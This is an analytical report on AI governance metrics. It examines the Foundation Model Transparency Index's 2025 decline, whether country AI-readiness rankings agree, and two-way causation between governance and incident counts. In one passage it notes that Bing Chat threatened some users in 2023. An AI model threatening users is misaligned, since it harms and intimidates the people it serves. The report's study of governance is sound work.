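| Indicators | original 100 | same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 derived from old ones, 55 new |

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) kept the 2023 indicators and the standard for earning a point to allow a direct comparison between the two years. But it asked companies to submit reports, whereas in 2023 the researchers had searched the internet for each company's disclosures, which can miss information. The companies' reports contained information on an average of 16.6 indicators that had not been public before, which accounts for much of the 21-point rise. Transparency did improve, since this information became public, but much of the improvement happened because the index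 asked for the reports.

Some of the rise may also reflect information that the 2023 search missed. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) used an AI agent to check their own searches on six companies. The agent found relevant information they had overlooked for an average of 13 indicators per company.

In 2025, seven of the 23 companies the researchers contacted agreed to write reports, compared with 14 of 19 the year before. The researchers compiled reports on six others themselves: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI.

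According to the abstract of the 2025 paper, the progress of 2024 "has deteriorated". The researchers also announced the result in Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), which gives the two averages "with this change in criteria in mind". Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025), a short news summary, calls the result "a significant decline from last year". Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) presented the two averages as a decline in disclosure. The Brazilian magazine Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) was more careful and told readers that the new criteria called for caution.

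### Different companies

Nine companies have scores for both 2024 and 2025. The table also shows 2023 scores for the six that the researchers have scored every time.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 |
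| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| **Average of these nine** | – | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| **Average of all companies scored** | 37 | 58 | 40.7 | −17.3 |

The index's average score fell by 17.3 points, from 58 in 2024 to 40.7 in 2025. About a third of that fall, 6.1 points, came from the nine companies scored in both years, whose average dropped from 55.3 to 49.2. The other 11.2 points came from companies joining or leaving the index. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined in 2025 with an average of 21.5, and the five companies that left had averaged about 63 in 2024.

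The 2024 average was also inflated because it covered only companies that had agreed to write a report. Five companies the researchers contacted, including xAI, did not agree and received no score. In 2025 the researchers scored six companies that did not write a report, and these averaged 25. If the five missing companies had scored 25 in 2024, that year's average would have been about 49 instead of 58.

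Average transparency scores returned to their 2023 level in 2025, reversing the progress of 2024, as Wan and colleagues write. But the six companies scored in all three years lost only about three-fifths of their 2024 gain, averaging 36 in 2023, 54 in 2024 and 43 in 2025.

Even the 6.1-point fall depends heavily on individual companies. It would be 10.8 points without IBM and only 2.3 without Mistral. Seven of the nine scores fell, so a typical company did lose points, but some of the losses were small. Two researchers scored every indicator separately in 2025 and agreed on 89.4% of the scores. That would give a Cohen's kappa of about 0.78, which is good by the standards of such scorecards. But they initially disagreed on about 11 indicators per company, so Amazon's two-point loss could easily be the result of a judgement call.

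Comparing the same companies in both years also leaves out companies that stopped cooperating. Microsoft submitted a report in 2024 but declined to in 2025, and the researchers did not score the company that year. If Microsoft had become more secretive, the comparison of the nine companies would not show it.

### Who wrote the report

Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024, but the researchers compiled the reports for both companies in 2025. The other seven developers wrote their own in both years, and their average score fell by only 1.9 points, from 56.0 to 54.1.

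In 2025, reports written by companies scored about twice as high as those written by the researchers. As with the AI Safety Index survey, this could be because companies disclose more when they respond or because companies that are already more open are more likely to respond.

Wan and colleagues tried to tell these explanations apart with six indicators that depend on something inherently public, such as whether the model's weights are available to download. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 out of 6 on these indicators, and the others averaged 3.5, or 76% as much. On the whole index, the others scored only 46% as much as the companies that wrote reports. This suggests that both explanations contribute, although six indicators are too few to estimate how much each does.

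The small fall among the seven could therefore mean that the change of method caused much of the decline at Anthropic and Mistral. It could also mean that companies that were becoming more secretive stopped writing reports. Anthropic's case is less clear than Mistral's because Anthropic's staff worked extensively with the researchers on its scores after the first draft.

### A different test

Comparing the same nine companies does not remove the effect of the new indicators, because all nine faced them at the same time. Suppose a company published the same information in both years and met 58 of the old indicators. In 2025 it might meet 5 of the 9 unchanged indicators, 18 of the 36 derived ones, some of which are stricter, and 18 of the 55 new ones. Its score would fall from 58 to 41 without any change in what it disclosed.

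The researchers had good reasons for changing the indicators. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which launched the index, said that later versions would adjust them as the technology and policy changed. By 2025, the old indicators awarded points for disclosures of little use, such as a description of a model's capabilities as vague as "text generation". A company must now list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have. To earn a point for a reproducible evaluation, it must publish its code and prompts.

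The researchers also updated the index by adding questions about synthetic data, which AI models generate for training other models, and about the technical standards that let AI agents work with other software. They added questions about the companies themselves, such as who reviews a model before release. Some of the new questions were hard to satisfy. Only IBM and Writer disclosed what their models cost to build, and no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its evaluation tests.

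However, some of the changes made points easier to earn. Companies now need to name only their five largest sources of each kind of data, not all of them. A developer that doesn't know how much energy training used because it trained its model on another company's computers can now earn the point by saying so and naming the company that does know. The researchers also gave companies example answers for the first time. Almost all of IBM's disclosures followed the format of these examples, so clearer instructions may account for part of its 31-point rise.

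The new test could therefore have raised some companies' scores and lowered others'. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the indicators, companies, reporting methods and flagship models may all have contributed to the fall in the average. They control for the change of companies but do not estimate how much of the remaining fall came from the new test.

### The nine unchanged indicators

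The most direct check would be to compare the same companies on the nine unchanged indicators, but nobody appears to have published the result. Wan and colleagues describe this as their most controlled comparison, but they give examples of changed disclosures instead of a total, and they do not name the nine indicators. Readers cannot identify the nine by name, because twelve indicators have the same name in both editions, so at least three of those must have changed in substance.

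The researchers could easily fill this gap. The project's public repository, Foundation Model Transparency Index, includes every developer's 2024 score on every indicator. With the list of nine and the matching 2025 scores, anyone could do the calculation in a few minutes.

The answer would still be imprecise. Nine companies and nine indicators give 81 scores a year, so changing one score would move the average by 1.2 percentage points. If the researchers disagreed as often on these indicators as on the rest, they would have initially disagreed on about nine of the 81 scores for 2025. The nine indicators also may not represent the other 91.

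### Evidence of a real decline

Several companies stopped publishing facts they had published a year earlier. These cases are better evidence of a real decline than the average scores, because they do not depend on how the index awards points.

- **AI21 Labs** disclosed in 2024 how much computation it had used to train its model (6 × 10²³ operations), along with its energy use of 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours and its carbon emissions. In 2025 it gave none of these figures for its new model and pointed to its computing providers' sustainability programmes instead. It also stopped disclosing the size of its training data.
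- **OpenAI** named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named nobody in 2025. It had also described in some detail how it enforced its usage policies for GPT-4, and it published much less on this for its later model o3.
- **Meta** published a technical report for Llama 2, which listed the kinds of behaviour that the model was supposed to avoid. It published no technical report for Llama 4 and no similar list.
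- **Mistral** went from a main model that anyone could download to one that it kept closed. However, Mistral itself had chosen the model for the 2024 edition and did not take part in 2025, so the two scores may say more about these two models than about the company as a whole.

Some declines in transparency do not show up in the scores. AI21 Labs reported in 2024 that it had trained its model on 768 Nvidia chips and 2,048 Google chips. In 2025 it reported "about 1,500 processors", roughly 60% of them from Nvidia. The company earned the point both times because a yes-or-no indicator does not distinguish precise answers from vaguer ones.

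Wan and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the overall decline, so the examples don't show its size. Disclosure also improved in some areas. IBM gained points in all three parts of the index, and Writer gained most of its points for downstream disclosures. Eight of the 13 companies disclosed how they protect their models from theft, while 11 of the 16 companies that had made voluntary commitments to the White House had published nothing on this by the end of 2024. The two groups of companies differ, but Wan and colleagues attribute part of the difference in disclosure to new disclosures companies made for the index.

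The fall in participation is further evidence of a decline in transparency. According to Stanford CRFM's results page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74% to 30%. This drop also depends partly on which companies the researchers contacted. One company that declined said it was not an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy. Companies may also have tired of answering 100 questions without becoming more secretive in other ways.

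The evidence suggests that OpenAI and Meta became less open about their main models. AI21 Labs also became less open in some respects, although it remained one of the most transparent companies. IBM and Writer probably became more open. The industry as a whole likely disclosed less, but this is unproven, and nobody can say by how many points.

### How to keep a series comparable

An index that never changes its indicators will eventually measure the wrong things. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the Human Development Index, a measure of countries' living standards, changed several times in the 1990s and 2000s and is still widely trusted. Researchers can link figures from before and after such a change in several ways.

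One way to separate the two effects is to score the same companies in the same year on both sets of indicators. Suppose the nine companies had averaged 52 on the old indicators in 2025. The fall from 55.3 to 52 would then reflect their behaviour, and the gap between 52 and the actual 49.2 would reflect the change in indicators. Statistical offices do much the same when they update the basket of goods in a consumer price index. They price both baskets for the same period and join the two series there.

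An overlap between the two tests would have required companies to answer up to 91 old questions on top of the 100 new ones, and more of them might have refused. The researchers could reduce this burden by asking only a few companies to answer both sets. But the new test may affect companies differently, so an adjustment based on a few of them could be wrong for the others.

A method that takes less work is to keep a fixed core of indicators and publish its average beside the full score. If the core had 40 indicators instead of nine, the nine companies would receive 360 core scores a year, and changing one score would move the average by less than 0.3 percentage points. The core would slowly go out of date, and companies might concentrate on the indicators they knew would return. The researchers would have to collect the information in the same way each time. In 2024 they kept all 100 indicators,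 but the switch to company-written reports still made the scores hard to compare with those of 2023.

The researchers could also rescore the 2024 disclosures under the 2025 rules. They published each company's 2024 report, so they could check, for instance, how many of the old capability descriptions would meet the stricter 2025 standard. Rescoring the nine companies on the unchanged and derived indicators would take 405 scores, less than a third of the 1,300 they assigned for the 2025 edition.

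Rescoring would not work well for the 55 new indicators. A company that said nothing about synthetic data in its 2024 report may not have been asked about it. Giving it a zero would make 2024 look less transparent than it was, which would hide part of any decline. The researchers could instead report the change since 2024 on the 45 indicators with a predecessor, and use the 2025 scores on the other 55 as a baseline.

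## Do country rankings of AI governance and readiness measure the same thing?

The main country rankings measure different things. Some publishers rate a government's ability to use AI, others its AI rules, and others the strength of the country's AI industry. Scores for governance alone agree more closely across rankings than overall scores do, but part of that agreement may only reflect how well a country is run. None of the rankings measures whether a country's AI rules reduce harm.

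### What each index scores

The table compares six indices. For Oxford Insights, AGILE and the Global Index on Responsible AI it uses the latest editions, and for the other three the editions that Levy Yeyati (2025), an economist in Buenos Aires, compared in *Are we ready for AI?*

| Index and edition | Countries | What goes into the score | US rank | China's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government AI Readiness Index, Oxford Insights (2025) | 195 | AI policy, governance, infrastructure, government use, industry, resilience | 1 | 8 |
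| AI Preparedness Index, IMF (2023) | 174 | Digital infrastructure, skills and labour policy, innovation, regulation | 3 | 29 |
| Global AI Vibrancy Tool, Stanford HAI (2024) | 36 | Research, notable AI models, education, economy | 1 | 2 |
| Global AI Index, Tortoise Media (2024) | 83 | Talent, research, infrastructure, government strategy, commercial activity | 1 | 2 |
| AGILE Index (2025) | 40 | AI development, risks, AI policy, public trust and research | 2 | 1 |
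| Global Index on Responsible AI (2026) | 135 | AI policy from a human rights perspective, civil society, general conditions | 27 | 42 |

China ranks anywhere from 1st to 42nd, depending on the index. Both ranks could be right, because AGILE includes AI research and industry in its score, while the Global Index on Responsible AI mainly covers rights and protections.

OECD (2026) launched the OECD.AI Index, the newest of the main indices, in February to track how far governments carry out its recommendation on AI. The index covers policy, infrastructure, research, skills and international cooperation.

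Indices with similar aims can also have different leaders. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American non-profit, rates how well countries' AI policies fit democratic values. In its *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025), the leaders among 80 countries were Canada, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. The Netherlands and the United Kingdom are also in the top ten of the Global Index on Responsible AI, but Japan is 24th, Canada 25th and South Korea 37th.

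### When the method changes

A country's rank may rise because the index changed, though governments and newspapers often treat a better rank as progress. Digital Watch's *Kazakhstan climbs global AI readiness ranking* attributed the country's 16-place rise in the latest Oxford Insights index to stronger policies, better digital infrastructure and wider use of AI in government. Kazakhstan may well have improved, but Oxford Insights had also changed its method. The 2024 edition had 40 indicators in three equally weighted pillars, according to *Data Critique*, a University of California web project. The 2025 edition (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026) had 69 indicators in six pillars. It also broadened the definition of readiness from how prepared a government is to use AI in public services to how far it can harness AI to benefit the public.

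China rose from 23rd to 8th in the same edition. Iida and colleagues think 8th still understates China's position, because outsiders have little access to data on its government projects.

Mistakes in an index can also change a country's rank. Oxford Insights released the 2025 edition in December, then replaced it in January 2026 because the scores and rankings were wrong. Cruz (2025), in *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index*, reported the country's rank as 49th. The corrected rank was 43rd, a change of six places, almost as large as the seven-place yearly rise that had made the news. The correction also moved South Korea from 8th to 5th and Taiwan from 26th to 31st.

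On the Global Index on Responsible AI, the United States fell from 5th in 2024 to 27th in 2026, and India from 25th to 46th. The publisher, a South African think tank named the Global Center on AI Governance, rebuilt the index between the two editions. Its methodology paper, *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, rules out comparing overall scores across editions. It compares only 14 indicators, and only on basic facts such as whether a country has a framework and whether it is binding. Some of the American fall may still be real, since the government repealed its main executive order on AI safety in January 2025.

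Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of the American repeal more directly in *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025*, and named the repeal as the main reason China overtook the United States. China led by only 0.2 points (70.1 to 69.9). The team had also added indicators and changed how it fills in missing data, and either change could easily move a score by that much.

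### How closely the rankings agree

Levy Yeyati calculated the correlation between the overall scores of each pair of indices. He started with those from Oxford Insights, the IMF, Stanford, Tortoise and the OECD, whose Going Digital toolkit covers the digital economy in general and is not the newer OECD.AI Index. The average correlation among these five was 0.47. Adding AGILE and the Global Index on Responsible AI lowered the average to 0.33. The Inter-American Development Bank's revised version, *Are We Ready for AI?* (2026), gives the same range.

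| Pair of indices | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Oxford Insights and IMF | 0.93 |
| Tortoise and Stanford | 0.88 |
| AGILE and IMF | 0.72 |
| AGILE and Oxford Insights | 0.50 |
| Stanford and IMF | 0.32 |
| Tortoise and OECD Going Digital | 0.05 |
| Global Index on Responsible AI and Stanford | −0.44 |

Levy Yeyati acknowledges that some of the disagreement may come from differences in coverage, dates and data sources. He used the 2023 edition of the Oxford Insights index and the 2024 edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI. Both have changed substantially since, so the correlation of 0.93 may not hold for the current Oxford Insights index.

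The correlation between two indices depends on how much the countries they cover differ. Oxford Insights and the IMF both cover most of the world, so the large gaps between rich and poor countries push the correlation up. Stanford's 36 countries are more alike. By a standard formula for this effect, a correlation of 0.93 among all countries would fall to about 0.78 in a group whose scores varied half as much, and to 0.64 in one whose scores varied a third as much, even though the indices would be no less accurate.

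The two lowest correlations in the table also look doubtful. Stanford gave the United States 75 points and the runner-up, China, 35. The United States also ranked 5th on the Global Index on Responsible AI, which should raise the correlation between the two indices, yet Levy Yeyati reports −0.44. He finds positive correlations between their infrastructure parts (0.37) and their education parts (0.28). Tortoise and Going Digital correlate at 0.05 overall but at between 0.25 and 0.49 on the four parts he compares. Totals can behave differently from their parts, but a spreadsheet error could also produce these results. The notes to one of the paper's charts give a count of 306 countries outside Latin America for the Oxford Insights index, while the paper's tables give 183 countries in all, so the data behind the chart probably include each country twice. Anyone who wants to rely on the two lowest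 figures should recalculate them from the published scores.

India is Levy Yeyati's most striking case. Its ranks on the seven indices range from 4th on Stanford's to 65th on the IMF's, a gap of 61 places. But Stanford's index ranks only 36 countries, so no country could rank 65th on it. India is in the top 11% of Stanford's list and the top 37% of the IMF's. Its relative position differs more between Stanford's index and AGILE, which ranks it 34th of 40.

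India could deserve a high rank in Stanford's tool, which takes into account its large AI research community, and a low rank for preparedness, because many of its people have poor internet access and little schooling.

### Error or different constructs?

A low correlation can mean that the indices measure different constructs, or that they measure the same one badly. Comparing components meant to cover the same subject helps separate these explanations.

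The indices' scores for innovation and research had an average correlation of 0.58. If each score had a reliability of 0.8, Spearman's correction for measurement error would give a true correlation of 0.58 / 0.8 = 0.73, so random error of that size would not fully explain why the correlation falls below 1. The scores also measure different things under similar labels. Stanford's research score correlates at 0.86 with Tortoise's but at only 0.02 with the IMF's score for "innovation and economic integration".

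Agreement is better on governance. Oxford Insights' score for governance and ethics correlates at 0.85 with the IMF's score for regulation and ethics. These two scores correlate at 0.76 and 0.73, respectively, with the Global Index on Responsible AI's score for government frameworks, which local researchers in each country compiled. Three teams using different methods therefore ranked countries in a broadly similar order, which is the best evidence that these scores have some validity.

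AGILE is the exception, as its score for governance instruments, such as strategies and laws, correlates at only 0.15 with Oxford Insights' governance score and 0.31 with the IMF's. Its correlation with Tortoise's score for government strategy is much higher, at 0.73. AGILE's smaller and richer group of countries could explain part of this pattern, but its scoring may also give more credit for strategies and other government activity than for legal protections.

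The components of a single index need not correlate either. Answers on an arithmetic test should correlate because they all depend on one skill. An index can include both a country's AI laws and its supply of computer chips because both matter, even though no single factor underlies them.

Hung (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance*, looked for a few underlying dimensions in eight indicators from a large AI dataset. It took six dimensions to capture 90% of the variation, so the indicators do not form a single scale. However, Hung had first removed near-duplicate indicators, which makes a high number of dimensions more likely.

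AGILE's score for governance environment, which includes AI risks, correlates at −0.34 with its score for governance instruments. A country can therefore gain points for its laws and lose points for having more AI incidents. Because incidents already affect AGILE scores, anyone relating those scores to incident counts would partly be comparing incidents with themselves.

### Does a correlation of 0.93 show validity?

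The close match between the Oxford Insights and IMF indices could mean that both measure readiness for AI well, or that both mostly measure whether a country has a capable government and good internet connections.

The Global Index on Responsible AI gives 30% of its weight to general conditions in a country, measured by 15 indicators from other organisations' data. These include the rule of law, cybersecurity, peace, the affordability of phones and the share of electricity from low-carbon sources. A country that scored 80 out of 100 on these indicators but had no AI policy or civil society activity would score 0.3 × 80 = 24 overall. That is higher than the average for Africa, which is 22 by the figures in the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*.

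There is a case for including such conditions, because an AI law does little in a country whose courts do not work. But if several publishers take their data on these conditions from the same few sources, their rankings will agree more closely, and any error in a shared source will affect every ranking that uses it.

Income does not seem to explain why the two indices agree. In Levy Yeyati's regressions, income per head and a marker for Latin America together account for 39% of the variation in Oxford Insights' scores and 43% in the IMF's. If the two indices had nothing else in common, they would correlate at no more than about √(0.39 × 0.43) = 0.41. With income and region controlled for, the correlation would still be around 0.88.

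The general quality of government is harder to rule out as an explanation for the correlation of 0.85 between the two governance scores. Researchers could test it by removing the influence of an established measure, such as the World Bank's rating of government effectiveness, from both sets of scores. If the correlation then fell close to zero, the scores would be measuring good government and almost nothing specific to AI. If it stayed high, they would share something more specific. Levy Yeyati suggests regressions with controls of this kind as future work.

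### Weights and averages

Suppose country A scores 90 for its AI strategy and 30 for oversight, while country B scores 58 for both. A ranks first by arithmetic mean, 60 to 58, but B ranks first by geometric mean, 58 to about 52 (√(90 × 30)).

The choice depends on whether a strong strategy can make up for weak oversight. Someone who thinks that rules without oversight achieve little should prefer the geometric mean.

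Rankings also depend on how the pillars are weighted. In the latest Oxford Insights ranking, a plain average of the six published pillar scores would move Denmark from 11th to 5th, and China from 8th to 12th, behind Norway and Spain. Oxford Insights weighted the pillars equally in 2024 but must now combine them differently, and this change may have contributed to China's rise.

The makers of the Global Index on Responsible AI commissioned an independent check that recalculated the ranking in dozens of ways, with different scales, weights and averages, to see how much these choices matter. The published intervals come from 13 of the simpler versions.

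| Country | Published rank | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 1–1 |
| United Kingdom | 7 | 6–11 |
| United States | 27 | 21–33 |
| China | 42 | 40–72 |
| South Africa | 77 | 48–79 |

The ranking is stable at the top and bottom but not in the middle. Across the simpler versions of the ranking, about a third of the countries moved by more than ten places. South Africa's published rank is close to its worst rank, and China's is close to its best.

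These intervals leave out the geometric mean, which changed the ranks most. Many countries have no policy on some subjects, and a zero sharply lowers a geometric mean. The check reduced this effect by adding 50 to each pillar score before taking the mean and subtracting 50 afterwards. With the same adjustment, country A in the example above would score about 56 instead of 52 and would still rank below B.

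### Rules on paper and rules in force

A country can have a non-binding AI strategy, or a binding law that it doesn't enforce. The latest report of the *Global Index on Responsible AI* covers 17 policy topics, such as children's rights and public procurement, and examined every case in which a country had an active framework on one of them. In developing countries, 78% of these cases relied on non-binding documents, compared with 42% in developed countries. The researchers found evidence of implementation in 55% of cases worldwide and 45% in developing countries.

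"Implementation" is used loosely here. The most common activities were training courses and workshops, which 70 countries had held. Only 28 countries had an independent oversight body, and 22 had a system for monitoring and evaluation. In Africa, governments had acted on 65.5% of their frameworks on labour and skills, where a training course is an obvious response, but on only 20.5% of those on ethics and sustainability.

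The scoring rules do little to separate strong measures from weak ones. A country can earn up to 22 points on each topic, 16 for its frameworks and 6 for government initiatives. A binding law earns 12 points and a guideline 7, but a binding document earns only one point more than a non-binding document of the same type. Each initiative earns 2 points, whether it is a workshop or an oversight body, and up to three count per framework.

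AI policy makes up 60 of the index's 100 points. If reviewers accepted three workshops on each of the 17 topics, a government could gain 6/22 × 60 = 16 points without passing any rules. Making every existing non-binding framework binding would add at most 1/22 × 60 = 2.7 points.

The EU's AI Act complicates the comparison further because it accounts for 51 of the 76 cases in which a topic gained a binding framework between the two editions. The researchers counted the Act separately for each of 21 member states. Most of its obligations did not yet apply when data collection ended in September 2025. The researchers looked for implementation in each country, so members did not earn implementation points automatically. Still, this one law raised the scores of countries as different as Latvia and Italy, and a statistician should not treat it as 21 independent decisions.

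The index does include some evidence of government conduct. The researchers found credible reports of governments using AI in unacceptable ways, such as biometric surveillance or social scoring, in 35 countries. One documented case lowers a country's score by 4%, and four or more lower it by 10%. A country with 60 points would lose 2.4 points for one case, no matter how serious it was. Countries with a free press and open records are also more likely to lose points, because outsiders can find the evidence. The researchers acknowledge both problems.

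AGILE's governance effectiveness pillar includes indicators for public trust in AI, the share of women among AI researchers, and the number of open models and publications. These are weak evidence of whether a regulator has ever stopped a harmful system. Better indicators of enforcement would be the number of inspections, orders, fines and successful complaints, along with the regulator's staff and budget. Even these would need careful interpretation, since a country with few fines may have a weak regulator or law-abiding companies.

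### Governments that "invest for the index"

Levy Yeyati warns that governments may "invest for the index" by spending on what raises their score instead of what their citizens need. Saudi Arabia's data and AI strategy, for example, sets a target of ranking among the top 15 countries in AI. He also says that the United Arab Emirates created AI ministries and recruited foreign experts partly to climb innovation rankings. He adds that several Latin American countries published strategies in English to be more visible to index makers, although the strategies had negligible budgets.

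The evidence is thin. Levy Yeyati himself calls the Latin American example anecdotal, and governments may hire experts because they want their expertise. He also works with the Inter-American Development Bank and proposes that it help to pilot an alternative index he designed. But governments do have an incentive to raise their scores with documents, which cost far less than infrastructure. In the latest Oxford Insights index, Egypt scores 100 for policy capacity and 48 for infrastructure, while Switzerland scores 39 and 69. Policy capacity covers a government's AI plans, its commitment of resources and its international cooperation, so a government can raise at least part of that score by publishing a plan.

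Trying to rise in a ranking can also do good. If a government, only to gain points, lets citizens appeal against automated decisions, they still have a right of appeal. The outcome depends on whether a country can earn the points without delivering the benefit.

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report is the best-known warning about country rankings. It ranked countries on how easy their rules made it to run a company, and many governments changed laws to move up. In 2020 the Bank found irregularities in the data for China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. Investigators it hired later reported that staff had changed China's data for the 2018 edition under pressure from senior managers, one of whom disputed the findings. The report had listed China 78th when it should have been 85th. The Bank ended the ranking in September 2021.

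An expert panel also criticised the Bank for selling advice to governments on how to improve their scores. Oxford Insights has a similar potential conflict of interest, because it both ranks governments and advises them on AI, and it invites them to send in evidence for the next edition. Nobody has shown that this affected a score, and none of the AI indices is known to have had manipulated data. Publishing the full dataset, as Oxford Insights does, makes manipulation easier to detect.

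As an alternative to a global ranking, Levy Yeyati proposes that each country choose its own goals and measure its distance from them. Governments would then have no reason to chase rank, but they could choose easy goals.

An index can also publish results by indicator without an overall rank, and governments can still act on those results. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), co-led by AGILE's chief scientist, Zeng Yi, examined 24 countries on 22 indicators and warned readers not to treat the results as a ranking. It found that fewer than 30% of the countries had stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

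## Which way does causation run between governance and incidents?

Causation runs both ways between AI governance and recorded incidents. Good rules can reduce harm, but serious incidents prompt new rules, and rules can uncover more harms. Rich countries that use a lot of AI also tend to have more rules and more incidents. A country with strong AI governance may therefore have a high incident count even if its rules work.

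### Five possible links

Each link between governance and incidents pushes the correlation between them in a particular direction.

| Link | Correlation between governance scores and recorded incidents |
|---|---|
| Governance reduces harm | Negative |
| Incidents prompt laws | Positive |
| Laws raise reporting | Positive |
| Wealth and AI use raise both | Positive |
| Publishing an index changes behaviour | Positive or negative |

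Well-governed countries may have more recorded incidents even if their rules prevent harm, because the other links between governance and incidents may add more to the count than the rules remove.

A scandal over Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, illustrates several of the links. In late December 2025, people began using Grok to sexualise photos of real people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in eleven days, according to 444's *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Several governments, notably Malaysia's, banned Grok, and some later lifted their bans because of new safety measures, according to OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images, Triggers Global Outrage* (2026). Governance probably reduced harm here, although public outrage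 also put pressure on the company.

The scandal also helped produce a law. Since 2 December 2026 the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, and HuffPost Greece's *Ευρωπαϊκή Ένωση* (2026) presents the ban as a response to Grok. But the European Parliament had called for action against "nudification" apps in November 2025, a month before the scandal, so Grok may have sped up a ban that was coming anyway.

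The EU's ban on non-consensual AI-generated nudes will probably increase incident reporting. People can now complain to national authorities or go to court, and the European Commission offers a complaint tool for some systems, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Each complaint or court case can become a news story and then a database entry. Jiao and colleagues point out that the main databases favour "legally visible" events, and a ban makes more events legally visible.

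Regulators' actions can also directly add entries to an incident index. OECD's *Grok AI Generates Harmful Deepfake Sexual Content, Prompting Global Regulatory Action* (2026), an entry dated 15 January, mentions investigations in Japan, the Philippines, Indonesia and the United States. Eight days later, the monitor added a separate entry on the same scandal, OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026).

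Laws that require companies to report incidents increase reporting of some kinds of incident more than others. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 27 provisions in force on reporting serious incidents, some of which governments had borrowed from existing rules for particular sectors. A borrowed rule may apply only to data breaches, service outages or suspicious transactions. A company would then have to report a chatbot that leaks customers' data, but might not have to report one that encourages self-harm.

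Reporting duties written specifically for AI are rarer. In May 2026 only the EU and California had them, with New York to follow in 2027, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*. The EU does not require authorities to publish the reports they receive, so regulators' counts may rise much more than those in public databases.

A law can be intended to increase incident reporting. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that the first aim of AI regulation should be to help people identify and study risks. One of their examples is Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some users in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on them. If a law had required a report, the public record of AI failures would have grown, and researchers would have learned more about the causes.

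Wealth and AI use are confounders because rich countries have more people using AI, more journalists to report on it and more officials to write AI policy. Confounding also occurs over time, since people report more incidents when the public pays more attention to AI, while use is also growing. Trout and colleagues describe the result as a "spurious positive correlation".

Researchers can control for AI use by comparing countries that use AI at similar rates, but this can hide part of a law's effect. If a country bans a chatbot and its residents stop using it, the ban reduces harm by reducing use. A comparison that holds use constant would leave out that benefit.

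Publishing an index can change behaviour in ways that raise or lower incident counts. In 2024, companies made new information public in response to requests for the Foundation Model Transparency Index. If a company tries to raise its score by disclosing its failures, its incident count rises. If it adds safeguards instead, the count should fall. Incidents can also affect the scores directly, as they do in AGILE and the AI Safety Index.

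### A law that raises reporting

Suppose a law reduces harm by a quarter and also triples the share of harms that reach a database.

| | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual harms | 1,000 | 750 | −25% |
| Reporting probability | 10% | 30% | × 3 |
| **Recorded incidents** | **100** | **225** | **+125%** |

The law reduces incidents, but the reported count more than doubles. With 750 incidents, the count would have fallen below its original 100 only if the reporting probability had stayed below about 13.3%.

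Researchers often deal with such problems by comparing the country with a similar one that passed no law. Here the second country has 100 recorded incidents in both years, so researchers using this method would attribute all 125 extra incidents to the law.

A comparison country removes changes that affect both places. If a wave of news about AI doubled the reporting probability everywhere, recorded incidents would go from 100 to 200 in the country without a law and from 100 to 450 (60% of 750) in the country with one. Dividing 4.5 by 2 gives 2.25, the same ratio as without the news. The comparison removes the effect of the news but not the extra reporting caused by the law, which occurred in only one country.

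Once reporting settles at its new level, incident counts can show the trend correctly again, but they can't show what difference the law made at the start. Reporting could take years to settle, as people learn that they can complain and companies learn what they must report.

### A law that follows a spike

Governments often act after an unusually bad year, which can make a useless law look effective. Suppose a country normally has 100 recorded incidents a year. One year a run of scams pushes the count to 160, and the government passes a law. The next year the count is 100 again. The law appears to have cut incidents by 37.5% (60 / 160), even though they would have fallen without it. This is regression to the mean, in which an extreme value is usually followed by one closer to the average.

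Comparison with a country that had no spike makes the mistake more convincing. That country's count stays at 100, so the comparison attributes the whole fall of 60 to the law. A fairer comparison would be with a country that had a similar spike but passed no law.

Using more years of data also helps. If the four years before the spike had 100 incidents each, the average for the five years before the law is 112, and the apparent reduction shrinks to 10.7%. Leaving out the spike year reduces it to zero, but that could also be a mistake. If the scammers had found a cheap new tool, the count might have stayed at 160 without the law, and the law would then have caused the whole drop.

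The EU's ban followed a spike in Grok incidents. X announced restrictions on Grok in January 2026, the European Parliament backed a ban in March, and the ban took effect in December. An analyst who compared Grok incidents in January 2026 with those in January 2027 would credit the ban with a fall that probably began about eleven months before the ban took effect.

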